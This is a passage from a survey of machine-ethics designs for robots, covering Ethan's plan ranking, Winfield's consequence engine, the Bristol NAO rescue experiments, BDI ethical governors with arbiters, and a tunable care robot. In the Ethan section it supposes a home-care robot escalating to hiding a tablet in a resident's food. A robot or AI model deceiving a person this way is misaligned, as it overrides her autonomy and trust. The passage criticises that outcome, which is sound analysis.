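GenEth, a system by Anderson and Anderson, makes finer comparisons. It uses machine learning to derive a principle from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. Each case compares two actions, using whole numbers to record how strongly features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy are present or absent. GenEth can therefore treat a large loss of privacy differently from a small one, which Ethan cannot do. However, the principles it derives are harder to understand. Dennis and Fisher describe a fairly simple case study in which a robot chose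 among tasks such as charging itself and reminding a patient to take medicine. The principle for this robot divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, each with its own verdict.

Dennis and Fisher left open how far principles need labels for severity and uncertainty. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) still listed the role of risk and uncertainty among the questions for future work, though she pointed to a method by Simon Kolker and colleagues that combines several principles with uncertainty.

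### How failure leads to graver plans

The team's remaining scenario shows what happens when plans fail. An uncrewed aircraft is cruising when an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The pilot may be malicious or just badly trained. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent requests a route to the right, follows it and waits briefly. Its sensor still reports that the intruder is approaching. The agent has now used its only lawful plan, so it calls the planner, which offers three more:

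- Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2).
- Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4).
- Making an emergency landing risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4) and with objects on the ground (rank 3), and breaks the rule about staying above 500 feet (rank 2).

The agent turns left, and the intruder matches the turn. Ethan excludes the left turn because the agent has already tried it. The two remaining plans each have one violation of rank 4, but returning to base has no other violations, so the agent heads for base and escapes. In each of its three attempts, the agent has chosen the least unethical plan left, moving from a plan with no labelled violation to one with a violation of rank 2 and then to one with a violation of rank 4.

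Without the exclusion, the agent could keep turning right until the two aircraft collided. But the rule permanently excludes a plan after a single failure. A second, lawful right turn might have worked once the intruder had committed to the other side, but the agent could no longer choose it. If the programmer sets the wait too short, the agent may also abandon a harmless plan that was about to succeed and take up a worse one.

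Moving to more serious plans as milder ones fail is reasonable for an aircraft about to collide, because the danger justifies them. But Ethan compares plans only with one another, not with the importance of the goal. Suppose the home-care robot's goal is for the resident to take her tablet, and she refuses. Its spoken reminder fails, so the robot messages her daughter. When that fails too, the planner's only other plan is to hide the tablet in the resident's food. Ethan's rule selects that plan because no milder one is left, however grave deception is under the policy and whether the tablet is a vitamin or heart medicine.

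A designer could add a plan to do nothing and label it with whatever harm inaction might cause. In the brake-failure scenario, continuing straight on is close to such a plan, and it has the most serious label of the three. For the vitamin tablet, doing nothing would rank well above deception, so the robot would choose it first, but the tablet would not get taken. If the robot still has the goal afterwards, Ethan excludes inaction as a plan that has already failed, and the robot moves on to the food. To prevent the agent from using plans below a chosen rank, the designer needs a veto rule that makes it give up the goal when only those plans remain.

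### The planner's labels

Charisi and colleagues point out that the agent relies on external entities to identify which of its possible actions affect which principles. The agent ranks plans by these labels, so if the planner leaves one out, the agent treats the plan as harmless in that respect, and a dangerous plan with no labels at all ranks first.

Labelling the same risks differently can change how plans rank. *Specifying Agent Ethics*, the 2024 paper by Dennis and Fisher, includes a simplified version of the low-fuel emergency with the same field and road, but it uses the four general principles about people, animals, the aircraft itself and property. Landing near the power lines and landing on the road each violate only the principle about property, so they would tie under the 2013 order. The paper still describes the power-line field as a risk to objects on the ground as well as to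 infrastructure, but the earlier labels separated the two plans by listing those risks as different principles.

The intruder scenario contains a more worrying case, in which the agent applied its order correctly but the label on one plan understated the danger. The planner warned of a possible collision with an aircraft for the return to base and the emergency landing, but not for the left turn. The intruder had already failed to take the expected evasive action, and it then matched the left turn too. If the left turn had carried a collision label of rank 4, the agent would have ranked it below the return to base and gone straight to that plan, which worked.

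Dennis and Slavkovik explain that, to verify the agent, the team replaced the planner with a component that generated plans with arbitrary labels. This let them check the agent's choices for every combination of labels, but not whether any label was true. The flight scenarios do not test the labels' accuracy either, because the labels were supplied in advance. A working planner would have to use cameras and maps during the flight to establish that the public road was empty.

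## Predicting consequences and proposing safer actions

A governor that only vetoes actions cannot prevent harm that comes from doing nothing. Suppose the home-care robot stands in the hall while the resident walks towards an open cellar door. The robot's controller has proposed no action, so a governor like Arkin's has nothing to check, and the resident can fall without the robot breaking a rule. An Ethan agent would also stay where it was unless it had a goal that concerned the resident.

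Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. To obey the second part, a robot has to predict what will happen to the person if it does nothing, and it needs at least one action that would change the outcome. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and their collaborators built three systems between 2014 and 2019 intended to meet these requirements.

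### The consequence engine

The roboticist Alan Winfield calls his version of the idea a consequence engine. It is a simulator that predicts, while the robot is running, what each of the robot's possible next actions would do to the robot and to the people nearby. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain it with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates four actions, and an evaluator scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

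| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

A veto on collisions and falls would still allow the robot to turn left or stand still, and the person would fall in either case. The simulation records the person's fall as a consequence of both actions, so standing still gets a score like any other option.

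The robot then selects an action using a short rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's danger score is 4 if the robot turns right and 10 for its other actions, so the robot turns right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. Winfield and his co-authors noted that this rule closely matches Asimov's first law, but did not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical.

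The rule applies however small the difference in the person's safety. If one action scored 3 for her and another scored 4, the robot would have to take the one that scored 3, even if this destroyed the robot. Losing a cheap robot this way may be acceptable, but the scores come from a rough simulation, and a difference of one point could easily be an error.

In an article on Robohub, Winfield described the engine as a governor that runs in parallel with the controller and only rules out actions. This resembles Arkin's veto, except that the engine works on a much longer list of candidate actions. If the list includes every move open to the robot, even those useless for its task, then blocking all but one amounts to choosing that one.

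### Rescuing one robot, or two

The team tested the engine with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, and used some of them as stand-ins for people. The robot with the engine was called the A-robot, after Asimov, and each stand-in was called an H-robot. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. A tracking system gave the A-robot the positions of the hole and every robot. The H-robots had no information about the hole and drove straight ahead, swerving only to avoid collisions.

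The candidates were 30 destinations on a grid around the hole and the A-robot's goal. The working program replaced the if-then rule with a sum of scores. One term favoured destinations close to the goal. When the simulation showed another robot in danger, a stronger term favoured destinations close to that robot. The program also penalised any move that would take the A-robot into the hole.

In the first trial, the A-robot was alone and always avoided the hole. In the second, one H-robot drove towards the hole. The A-robot left its route, came close enough to make the H-robot swerve, and then continued to its goal. It succeeded on every run, although the team did not publish the number of runs.

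The third trial added another H-robot, with both of them heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave the results of the 33 runs:

| H-robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

The A-robot rescued at least one H-robot in about 58% of runs. In the rest it saved neither, although according to Winfield it had enough time to save one. Videos of those runs showed it starting towards one H-robot, then turning towards the other almost at once. Winfield called this "dithering", though he later agreed with a reader that it was too anthropomorphic to say the robot changed its mind.

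This happened because the engine kept no memory of its previous decision and started again every half second from the robots' current positions. Since the two H-robots were in nearly equal danger, a tiny change could reverse the order of the scores and make the A-robot turn round. The robots' starting places and times were never exactly the same, so on some runs the engine happened to detect danger to one H-robot early enough for the A-robot to rescue it.

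However, discarding old predictions let the engine correct its errors as the A-robot came closer. The simulation assumed that an H-robot would continue in a straight line at its current speed, but real robots deviate slightly from this, so updating less often would have made rescues less accurate. The A-robot lacked the commitment of a BDI agent, which could form an intention to rescue one particular robot and keep that intention while updating its prediction of the robot's path.

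Winfield and his co-authors considered adding a rule for choosing between the H-robots but decided against it, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule and partly to test a balanced dilemma. Leaving the rule out seems too cautious as a design principle. A robot that picks one person at random and sticks to its choice makes no judgement about whose life is worth more, and it would probably have rescued somebody in most of the 14 failed runs. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that robots in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* do this when two courses of action seem equally harmful.

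Leaving out the rule doesn't guarantee impartiality either. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the scenario on a five-by-five grid. Using model checking, they found that one of the two people never fell into the hole but the other sometimes did, even though the program contained no preference between them. The robot's first move always took it to the same corner, where the hole could lie between the robot and the second person.

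### A layer that makes its own proposals

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used NAO robots, which are small humanoids, and replaced the grid with at most five candidates: two fixed locations and three points on the person's predicted path. They also made the robot less likely to switch back and forth. Their ethical layer combined the predictions for each candidate into one desirability score and imposed the best candidate only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next. This margin filters out noise when one person is in danger, the only case they tested. If two people were in equal danger, the two rescues would have similar scores, so the layer would impose neither.

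Two features of this design remained unsatisfactory. The robot's ordinary controller generated the rescue points, so, as Dennis and Fisher observed, the controller was already taking ethics into account implicitly. And the single score was hard for people to interpret and for a model checker to handle. In their 2019 system, Bremner and colleagues moved the generation of rescue points into the ethical layer and replaced the score with explicit comparisons. About once a second, the layer goes through these steps:

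1. The controller proposes tasks, which in the experiments were walking to object A or to object B.
2. The simulation module predicts the result of each task for the robot and the person. It reports several separate measurements, such as the person's final distance from danger.
3. The ethical decision module, a small BDI agent, checks whether every proposed task would leave the person too close to danger. If so, it calls the planner module.
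4. The planner proposes three points where the robot could intercept the person: the earliest point that the robot can reach in time, and two more further along the path. The simulation module tests these as well.
5. The decision module compares all the tasks and passes the best one to the part of the controller that moves the robot.

The planner runs only when every ordinary task fails the test. This saves time, but if one of the controller's own tasks keeps the person just beyond the danger threshold, the layer does not look for a safer one. The trigger also depends only on danger to the person, so the robot would not call the planner to find a less damaging way to obey an order.

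The decision module uses only part of the BDI model. It has beliefs, and rules with guards and bodies, but no goals, because the team did not want it to pursue an outcome of its own. When it selects a task, it adds a belief that this is the current task, which the controller reads. On the next cycle it compares the tasks again, without favouring the one already under way. The BDI style made the reasoning readable, but it did not add the commitment to a chosen task that the 2014 robot lacked.

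In each cycle, a recorder called the ethical black box, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, logs the robots' positions, the candidate tasks and their measurements, the agent's beliefs, the rule it used and the result of every comparison, all with time stamps. If the robot blocked somebody's way for no apparent reason, an investigator could find out whether the simulator had predicted a danger that did not exist or the rules had produced a poor response to a correct prediction. Bremner and colleagues wanted people outside the manufacturer to have access to such records. Some carmakers had already fitted data recorders but had let only their own experts see the data.

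### Asimov's laws as an ordering

Besides the first law, the team's test code included Asimov's second law, which requires a robot to obey people unless this would break the first, and his third, which requires it to protect itself unless this would break either of the others. To compare two tasks, the decision module goes through the following measurements in order and stops at the first one that separates them:

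1. The person's distance from danger, for which more is better.
2. The robot's distance from the place to which a person has ordered it, for which less is better. The module skips this measurement if there is no order.
3. The robot's own distance from danger, for which more is better.
4. A practical measurement that the team added. If the person is far from danger, the module prefers the task that gives the robot the longest wait at the meeting point, which allows for errors in the predicted arrival times. If the person is close to danger, it prefers the shortest walk, because a walking NAO may fall over.

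As in Ethan, a lower item on the list never outweighs a higher one, but this module compares distances instead of labels and has a threshold for each. If two tasks both meet a threshold, the module treats them as equal on that measurement. For example, if the threshold for the person's distance from danger is 1.5 metres, tasks that leave her 2 metres and 3 metres away count as equally safe, so the module then considers orders. A task that leaves her 1.4 metres away ranks below both, but above one that leaves her 1.2 metres away. Unlike the 2014 rule, the thresholds prevent trivial differences between safe outcomes from overriding an order.

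The thresholds are also ethical choices. Bremner and colleagues note that a higher threshold for the robot's own danger makes the robot more inclined to protect itself. A higher threshold for the person's danger would give the robot more reasons to disobey her. The published formal definition appears to have its inequalities reversed, so anyone rebuilding the system should follow the explanation in the text.

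In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) warn more generally that people could alter this kind of ethical layer to serve harmful ends.

### The 2019 experiments

Two NAO robots took part, one with the ethical layer and one as the stand-in for a person. They walked in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres that contained object A, which the team had designated as dangerous, and object B, which was safe. Each robot stopped if it came within half a metre of the other. The team kept the same controllers throughout and varied the robots' destinations and whether the stand-in had given an order:

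| Experiment | Stand-in | Ethical robot's destination | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, without an order | Went to B instead |
| Obedience | Stood still | A, by order | Went to A |
| Save human | Walked towards A | B, without an order | Stopped the stand-in, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | Walked towards A | A, by order | Stopped the stand-in, then went to A |
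| Save human with the added rules | Walked towards A | B, without an order | Stopped the stand-in closer to A, then went to B |

In the logged "save human" run, both of the controller's tasks would have let the stand-in come too close to A, so the planner added three interception points. The furthest of these was also too close to A. The other two kept the stand-in safe and there was no order to obey, so under the ordering the module chose the point that left the ethical robot further from danger. The simulated walking times were slightly wrong, and the ethical robot arrived from the side instead of meeting the stand-in on its path. Replanning every second corrected enough of the error for the rescue to succeed.

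With the added rules, the module selected the point that gave the robot a longer wait, and the robot did meet the stand-in on its path, but much nearer to the dangerous object. The team had also reduced the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that these rules could work in the small arena, so the last experiment is not a clean comparison with the "save human" run.

For each experiment, Bremner and colleagues reported a single run, which they described as representative of several. They did not report the total number of runs or any failures, so the experiments show that the layer can follow the ordering on a real robot, but not how often it succeeds. The first four experiments repeat ones done with the 2017 system, for which Vanderelst and Winfield had plotted the paths from five runs. None of the NAO experiments put two people in danger. The 33 runs with e-pucks remain the best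 evidence from these trials of how such a layer fails, although they tested an earlier design.

### What the simulator assumes about people

In the 2019 system, the simulated person always walks in a straight line towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within half a metre. The team programmed the stand-in to behave the same way, so the experiments could not show what would happen when these assumptions were wrong. The 2017 experiments also made prediction easier for the robot. It inferred the stand-in's destination from the direction of its gaze, and Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed the stand-in to look where it was going.

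Real people would be harder to rescue. After an interception, the stand-in for the human stayed where it was, and the layer let the ethical robot leave because it no longer predicted any danger. A person would probably step around the robot and carry on. She might also trip over it, a risk the NAO simulation left out because it treated every close approach as a safe stop.

The assumption that the person is unaware of the danger matters even more, because it justifies stopping her. In this simulation, a resident who walks towards a smoking pan to turn off the stove looks exactly like someone about to burn herself by accident. The robot would block her way and might make the fire worse. If she ordered it to move, it would rank her supposed safety above the order. Dennis and Fisher consider a home-support robot whose owner smokes, and suggest that it might check that the owner knows the risks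 and then leave the owner alone. Such a robot has to ask about the person's wishes, since it can't infer them by extrapolating the person's path.

Dennis and Fisher also point out that simulation predicts physical safety much better than it predicts risks to autonomy or to privacy within a family. A simulator could predict that the home-care robot will collide with the resident in her bathroom, but it could not predict from her movements whether she would mind her daughter learning about her heart tablets.

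Vanderelst and Winfield gave a reasonable answer to some of these worries, arguing that a robot's model of a person needs only as much detail as its job demands. Their examples were narrow tasks, such as a shopping assistant predicting when to approach a customer and a nursing robot estimating whether a patient is comfortable while it lifts her. This approach works best when a robot does one thing, because a general household robot would need a much broader model. In *Experiments in artificial theory of mind*, Winfield (2018) acknowledged that his simulation "falls far short of a full artificial theory of mind", which is the ability to predict what others will do by modelling their minds.

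More recent work on household robots simulates people who do more than walk in a straight line. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) presents a framework for proactive robots in which a written prompt describes a person's plans for the next two hours and what has happened so far that day. The simulation predicts how the person will react to something the robot has done unasked. For example, she may leave a remote control where the robot put it but put back a raw steak that it moved. This is closer to how people respond to unrequested help, but the framework is not an ethical governor, and a person's acceptance of an action does not show that it was ethical. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) is closer in subject to the Bristol work and cites both the 2019 system and the research on Ethan.

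### Time to think

Prediction takes time, and a robot trying to prevent an accident has little of it. In the 2014 trials, the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of activity in each half-second cycle. The team used this time to test 30 candidate actions, simulating each one 10 seconds ahead. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have cut the number of candidates to 15. The e-puck robot was not powerful enough to run the simulator, so a laptop ran it and communicated with the robot by Wi-Fi.

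The experiments were also slow. In 2019 the stand-in walked at about 2 centimetres a second and the ethical robot at twice that speed. The robot made a decision about once a second, so the stand-in moved about 2 centimetres between decisions. A person walking normally would cover more than a metre in that time. A faster computer could shorten the time between decisions, but the robot would still have to move faster than the person or start much closer to the danger.

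Even successful prediction can slow a robot's ordinary work. Scientific American reported that one of Winfield's robots took 50 percent longer to cross a corridor when it anticipated another robot's movements than when it went straight across. The delay may be justified if it avoids collisions, but someone has to decide how much is acceptable, particularly if the robot is on its way to someone who needs help.

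### Which actions get considered

The 2014 system tested every destination on its grid, so it was unlikely to miss a useful move. Bremner and colleagues doubted this would work outside a small arena, because most settings do not divide neatly into squares and there would be too many actions to simulate.

Their planner went to the other extreme and used a fixed procedure for three interception points. They acknowledged that the procedure would not generalise and was unlikely to find the best plan even in their own arena. It worked because they knew in advance what kind of accident would happen and how the robot could stop it. Interception points would not help a resident who has left a pan on the stove, so someone would have to write another procedure.

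More surprisingly, the robot never called out a warning. NAO robots can speak, and in the 2017 experiments the stand-in gave its orders aloud, but every candidate action in both NAO systems was a walk to some location. The simulator treated the person as unaware of the danger, so a warning might have been enough. It would also have interfered less with her freedom than blocking her path, although none of the measurements would have reflected this.

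Bremner and colleagues suggested that future work could use machine learning to search for better plans, testing promising candidates and using the results to choose what to test next. Such a search needs a single overall score to improve, and they recognised that it would be difficult to combine the separate measurements into a score that reflected the decision module's reasoning. They had removed the single score from the 2017 design because people could not easily understand it. A learned planner would bring one back, and that score would determine which actions the ethical rules compare.

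## Several ethical reasoners and an arbiter

The 2019 Bristol robot compared its tasks using distances and times. It could use these measurements to detect that a person was about to reach a dangerous object, but not whether the person minded being stopped. Dennis and Fisher had argued in 2018 that a system dealing with safety, privacy and autonomy needs different ways of gathering evidence about each.

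Dennis and Fisher thought that simulating information flows might reveal privacy risks on social media, but would probably not be enough for a small group such as a family and its health workers. They therefore proposed an architecture with several evidential reasoners and one arbiter. The underlying system submits its options, each reasoner assesses them for a single ethical feature, such as politeness, and the arbiter uses the assessments to choose an option. This division lets engineers verify the arbiter's logic separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher acknowledged that the architecture did not itself solve any of the problems they had identified.

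### From request to action

Dennis and Fisher later built a general version with two colleagues in Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter. Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, divide the governor into three types of BDI agent. The supplied code handles the messages between them, and developers add the rules for their own application. A request goes through these steps:

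1. The execution agent, which carries out actions, asks every evidential reasoner for a suggestion.
2. Each reasoner uses its own beliefs and rules to choose one action. It sends the arbiter that action, its own type (such as "safety") and a statement, which is either a score or one of the labels "yes", "no" and "maybe".
3. The arbiter counts the replies and waits for the last one.
4. It selects one or more of the proposed actions and sends them to the execution agent.
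5. The execution agent performs the action. If it has received several, it first chooses among them.

Developers decide which actions need ethical reasoning, and the execution agent performs all others without it. If the developers don't mark "enter a room" as ethically sensitive, a privacy reasoner cannot keep the home-care robot out of the bathroom.

In the published code, the reasoners produce the options themselves, because the execution agent's request contains no candidate action. In the 2018 proposal, they assessed options that the system had submitted. The change makes the governor proactive, since a safety reasoner can suggest a warning that the robot had no plan to give. However, the arbiter receives only one action from each reasoner, without the other reasoners' assessments of it. The code also sets no time limit for replies, so if one reasoner fails to reply, the arbiter makes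 no decision for that request.

### Arbitration by scores

Cardoso and colleagues provide two arbiters. The first, which they call utilitarian, multiplies each reasoner's score by a weight for that type of reasoner and chooses the proposal with the highest result.

They tested it in a simulated grid where a person walks between target positions and a robot tries to keep her out of radiation. Cells with low, medium and high radiation are yellow, orange and red. When the person is in danger, the safety reasoner proposes moving towards her or, if the robot is already near, warning her. It scores this proposal 3 for a red cell, 2 for orange and 1 for yellow. The autonomy reasoner proposes moving away from her, or staying put if the robot is not near. Its score is 3 if she is "annoyed", meaning the robot has been next to her for at least four steps in a row. If the robot is near and she is in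 danger but not annoyed, the score is 1.

Suppose safety has a multiplier of 1.2, autonomy has a multiplier of 1, and the person is annoyed. If she is approaching a red cell, the safety score of 3 becomes 3.6, which exceeds the autonomy score of 3, so the robot warns her. If the cell is orange, the safety score of 2 becomes 2.4, which is below the autonomy score, so the robot moves away without warning her.

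Since the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 3, a multiplier of 1.2 only breaks ties in favour of safety. Multipliers of 1.1 and 1.4 would produce the same choices. Above 1.5, a safety score of 2 outweighs an autonomy score of 3, and the robot starts warning people about orange cells even when they are annoyed. A developer who adjusted the multiplier in small steps would see no effect for a while and then an abrupt change.

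Cardoso and colleagues ran the simulation for 200 steps at each of four settings:

| Multipliers (safety / autonomy) | Warnings | Steps in red / orange / yellow cells | Longest run of annoyed steps | Safety / autonomy proposals chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 / 1 | 79 | 0 / 1 / 12 | 4 | 166 / 34 |
| 3 / 1.5 | 77 | 0 / 1 / 12 | 10 | 168 / 32 |
| 1 / 3 | 13 | 0 / 1 / 18 | 3 | 13 / 187 |
| 1 / 3.5 | 0 | 3 / 4 / 11 | 1 | 0 / 200 |

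Giving autonomy more weight increased the person's exposure. She spent 13 steps in radiation at the first setting, 19 at the third and 18 at the fourth, but three of those 18 were in red cells. The second setting, which gave safety more weight, did not reduce her exposure, and the longest run of steps in which she was annoyed rose from 4 to 10. Cardoso and colleagues explain that the warnings already had high scores, so a larger multiplier did not produce more of them.

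In the third setting, the multiplier is 3, so autonomy's lowest possible result is 3, which is also the highest that safety can reach. Safety can therefore tie but never win outright, which the team does not discuss. The printed code replaces the current best proposal only when the next one scores strictly higher, so the first proposal it reads wins a tie. If the simulation ran this code, all 13 safety choices were ties, and the robot gave its 13 warnings only because the arbiter read the safety proposal first. With a multiplier of 3.5, there were no ties and the robot gave no warnings.

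Each setting was run only once, so small differences in the table may not mean much. The study also measures autonomy very narrowly, as freedom from a robot standing too close. The autonomy reasoner always proposes that the robot keep its distance, even though a warning about radiation leaves the person free to walk on and arguably helps her make her own decision.

### Arbitration by yes, no and maybe

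The second arbiter uses labels instead of scores. The team calls this a simple form of deontic logic, though the labels are much simpler than that logic's operators. In the demonstration, a smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room, and four reasoners each have one action to propose:

| Reasoner | Proposal | "Yes" if | "No" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (rank 1) | Warn the parents | They are at home | They are out and smoking is legal for minors |
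| Legal (rank 2) | Warn the authorities | Smoking is illegal for minors, this is a repeat and the parents are out | Smoking is legal for minors |
| Privacy (rank 3) | Warn the teenager | This is the first time | This is a repeat and the parents are at home |
| Reliability (rank 4) | Log the event | Logging is on and there is enough smoke | Logging is off |

In all other cases, the label is "maybe". The arbiter forwards all the proposals labelled "yes". If there are none, it forwards the "maybe" proposal from the reasoner with the best rank (the lowest number). If every label is "no", the house does nothing.

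In the published run, the house has no information that smoking is illegal, that the parents are at home or that the teenager has smoked before. The privacy reasoner returns "yes", the safety and legal reasoners return "no", and the reliability reasoner returns "maybe". The house warns the teenager.

The same rules give a harsher result in a case the team did not publish. Suppose that smoking is illegal for minors, the teenager has smoked before, the parents are out and there is only a little smoke. The legal reasoner returns "yes" and the other three return "maybe", so the house reports the teenager to the authorities. Safety has the best rank, but the arbiter uses ranks only when no proposal has a "yes". With more smoke, logging would also get a "yes", and the execution agent would perform whichever action came first in the list it received, regardless of rank.

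The printed plan also fails to delete its choices after sending them, so a second request could return the action chosen for the first. A demonstration with a single request would not reveal this fault.

### Neither sums nor vetoes

The scored arbiter picks the proposal with the largest *mᵢuᵢ*, where *mᵢ* is reasoner *i*'s multiplier and *uᵢ* is the score it gives its own proposal. Scores are not added when reasoners make the same proposal, so agreement between them carries no extra weight. For example, the home-care robot might have three reasoners with equal multipliers. The safety reasoner proposes entering the bathroom, with a score of 3, while the privacy and autonomy reasoners both propose knocking and calling out, each with a score of 2. The robot enters the bathroom, although knocking has a combined score of 4. This is closer to an auction than to utilitarianism as philosophers usually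 understand it, which adds up the benefits and harms of each action.

The arbiter could not fully solve the problem by adding the scores it receives, because it receives no safety score for knocking. Each reasoner would have to score every candidate action *a* so that the arbiter could find the action with the largest total, Σ *mᵢuᵢ(a)*. Adding scores would also make it necessary again to decide what counts as one principle, which is difficult, since two reasoners that both measured safety would count the same danger twice.

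A reasoner cannot veto another's proposal, because answering "no" only withdraws its own. When the legal reasoner proposes reporting the teenager, the privacy reasoner cannot send an objection. In the scored version, it could only try to give its own proposal a higher score. Cardoso and colleagues compare their yes/no/maybe arbiter to classical ethical governors, but in Arkin's design a single prohibition that applied blocked the attack, whatever the other rules allowed.

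Both limits come from the supplied code, and developers can write their own arbiter. They can also program the execution agent to refuse the arbiter's choices, although the robot in the radiation study carried out every one. A real veto would also require the reasoners to have access to one another's proposals or assess a shared list.

The team planned to have each reasoner send a formula explaining why it had made its proposal and which beliefs it had used. This was partly to let a safety reasoner that uses scores work alongside an autonomy reasoner that uses deontic rules, which would also require an arbiter able to compare their proposals. The team also planned to move the governor to JaCaMo, which combines Jason with a system for organising agents into roles. This would simplify the messages but leave the ethical reasoning as difficult as before. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* points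 out that JaCaMo notifies an agent when it has a new obligation but gives it no means of reasoning about norms.

### A care robot with an adjustable character

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a governor whose components do assess every candidate action. It supervises a simulated care robot that is not a BDI agent. The design builds on pro-social rule breaking, which is breaking a rule for the good of others. *Immune Moral Models?* (2021) notes that professionals in healthcare and hospitality do this despite having guidelines. To study when people do it, the paper's experiment asked them to choose between giving a vaccine to someone at high risk, as a rule required, and giving it to a celebrity who could promote it.

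The care robot reminds a resident to take her medicine. She acknowledges the reminder but does not take it. The robot can alert a care worker, record the missed dose or remind her again. For each possible action, the governor gathers three kinds of evidence:

- A rule checker applies two rules: obey the resident's instructions, and report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.
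- A utility module estimates the effects on her wellbeing and autonomy. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, only recording the missed dose scores 0.5, and reporting her scores −0.7. Each further reminder costs another 0.1.
- A knowledge base finds the three most similar past cases and returns an expert's opinion of the action and the value behind it. An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience supplied the opinions.

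An evaluator then combines the results. It follows the rules and the expert when they agree. Otherwise it uses the robot's "character", a set of adjustable settings for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks. Suppose the expert's cases count against reporting the resident, for the sake of her autonomy. The evaluator rejects the report if the report's autonomy score is below (*C* − 10)/10, where *C* is the robot's autonomy setting. With *C* at 8 the limit is −0.2, so a report scoring −0.7 is rejected. With *C* at 2 the limit is −0.8, so the same report remains an option unless it carries too much risk.

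Ramanayake and Nallur tried four characters with three types of medicine, and with either no earlier missed doses or two. For insulin, and for blood-pressure medicine after two missed doses, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident broke her first acknowledgement. Character mattered most for a painkiller:

| Character | No earlier missed doses | Two earlier missed doses |
|---|---|---|
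| High autonomy, very low risk | Keeps reminding her | Keeps reminding her |
| High autonomy, high risk | Records it after two more reminders | Records it after one more reminder |
| Moderate on all settings | Records it after two more reminders | Keeps reminding her |
| High wellbeing, high risk | Alerts the care worker after the second broken acknowledgement | Alerts the care worker at once |

The most cautious of the robots set to favour autonomy never stops reminding the resident, because recording the missed dose carries more risk than its character allows. Ramanayake and Nallur call this predictable but not ideal. A resident who has decided against a painkiller might well feel more respected by the other robots.

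Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The other was a 2, for the moderate robot that kept reminding the resident about the painkiller. These ratings are weak evidence that the robots behaved well, because the ethicists had to consider each robot's character, its rules and the expert's opinion. One ethicist gave two robots only 3 for alerting the care worker about missed blood-pressure medicine, reasoning that robots with such a strong preference for autonomy should have overridden the expert. The ethicist was judging whether the robots acted consistently with their settings, and someone still has to decide whether those settings are right for the resident.

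The settings also limit what a care home can ask for. No combination of values would produce a robot that alerts staff quickly about a painkiller but leaves more to the resident when the medicine is for blood pressure. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that a different model of character could solve this. Staff can also revise the expert cases, and the governor logs which cases influenced a decision, so staff can find the ones to change.

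### Learned evidence and debate

More recent designs combine explicit reasoning with machine learning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds an ethics module, run by a reasoning unit, to an agent that learns by trial and error. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes governors, including the GRACE architecture, that combine learned risk estimates with symbolic reasoning about obligations. In the Jason system, a similar design would have a trained model do part of an evidential reasoner's work, and the rules that use its output would remain readable.

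*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) lets one agent challenge another's position, which the Jason reasoners cannot do. An adjudicator scores the ethics of both sides' arguments from 0 to 1 and includes the scores in a weighted combination. However, these scores measure how well each agent argues under a chosen ethical system, so a skilfully defended harmful proposal might score higher than it should.

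*Mechanical Conscience* also objects that earlier governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a system has deviated from acceptable behaviour. The objection applies to the radiation grid, where the safety reasoner's score depends on the colour of the cell that endangers the person and ignores the radiation she has already received, so her twelfth yellow cell gets the same score as her first.

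## Writing norms in logic

The yes, no and maybe labels in Cardoso and colleagues' arbiter capture little of the structure of real norms. A norm may have a deadline or an exception, or it may specify what to do after someone breaks another norm. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, expresses norms precisely, but its standard version can produce a contradiction when an agent breaks a rule.

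### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic adds three operators to ordinary logic. If φ is a statement such as "the robot enters the bedroom", O(φ) means that φ is obligatory, F(φ) that it is forbidden and P(φ) that it is permitted. Obligation is enough to define the other two:

F(φ) ≡ O(¬φ)

P(φ) ≡ ¬O(¬φ)

Entering is forbidden if staying out is obligatory, and permitted if staying out is not obligatory. Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, also has an axiom called D, which excludes contradictory obligations:

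¬(O(φ) ∧ O(¬φ))

Given the definition of permission, axiom D amounts to O(φ) → P(φ), so whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

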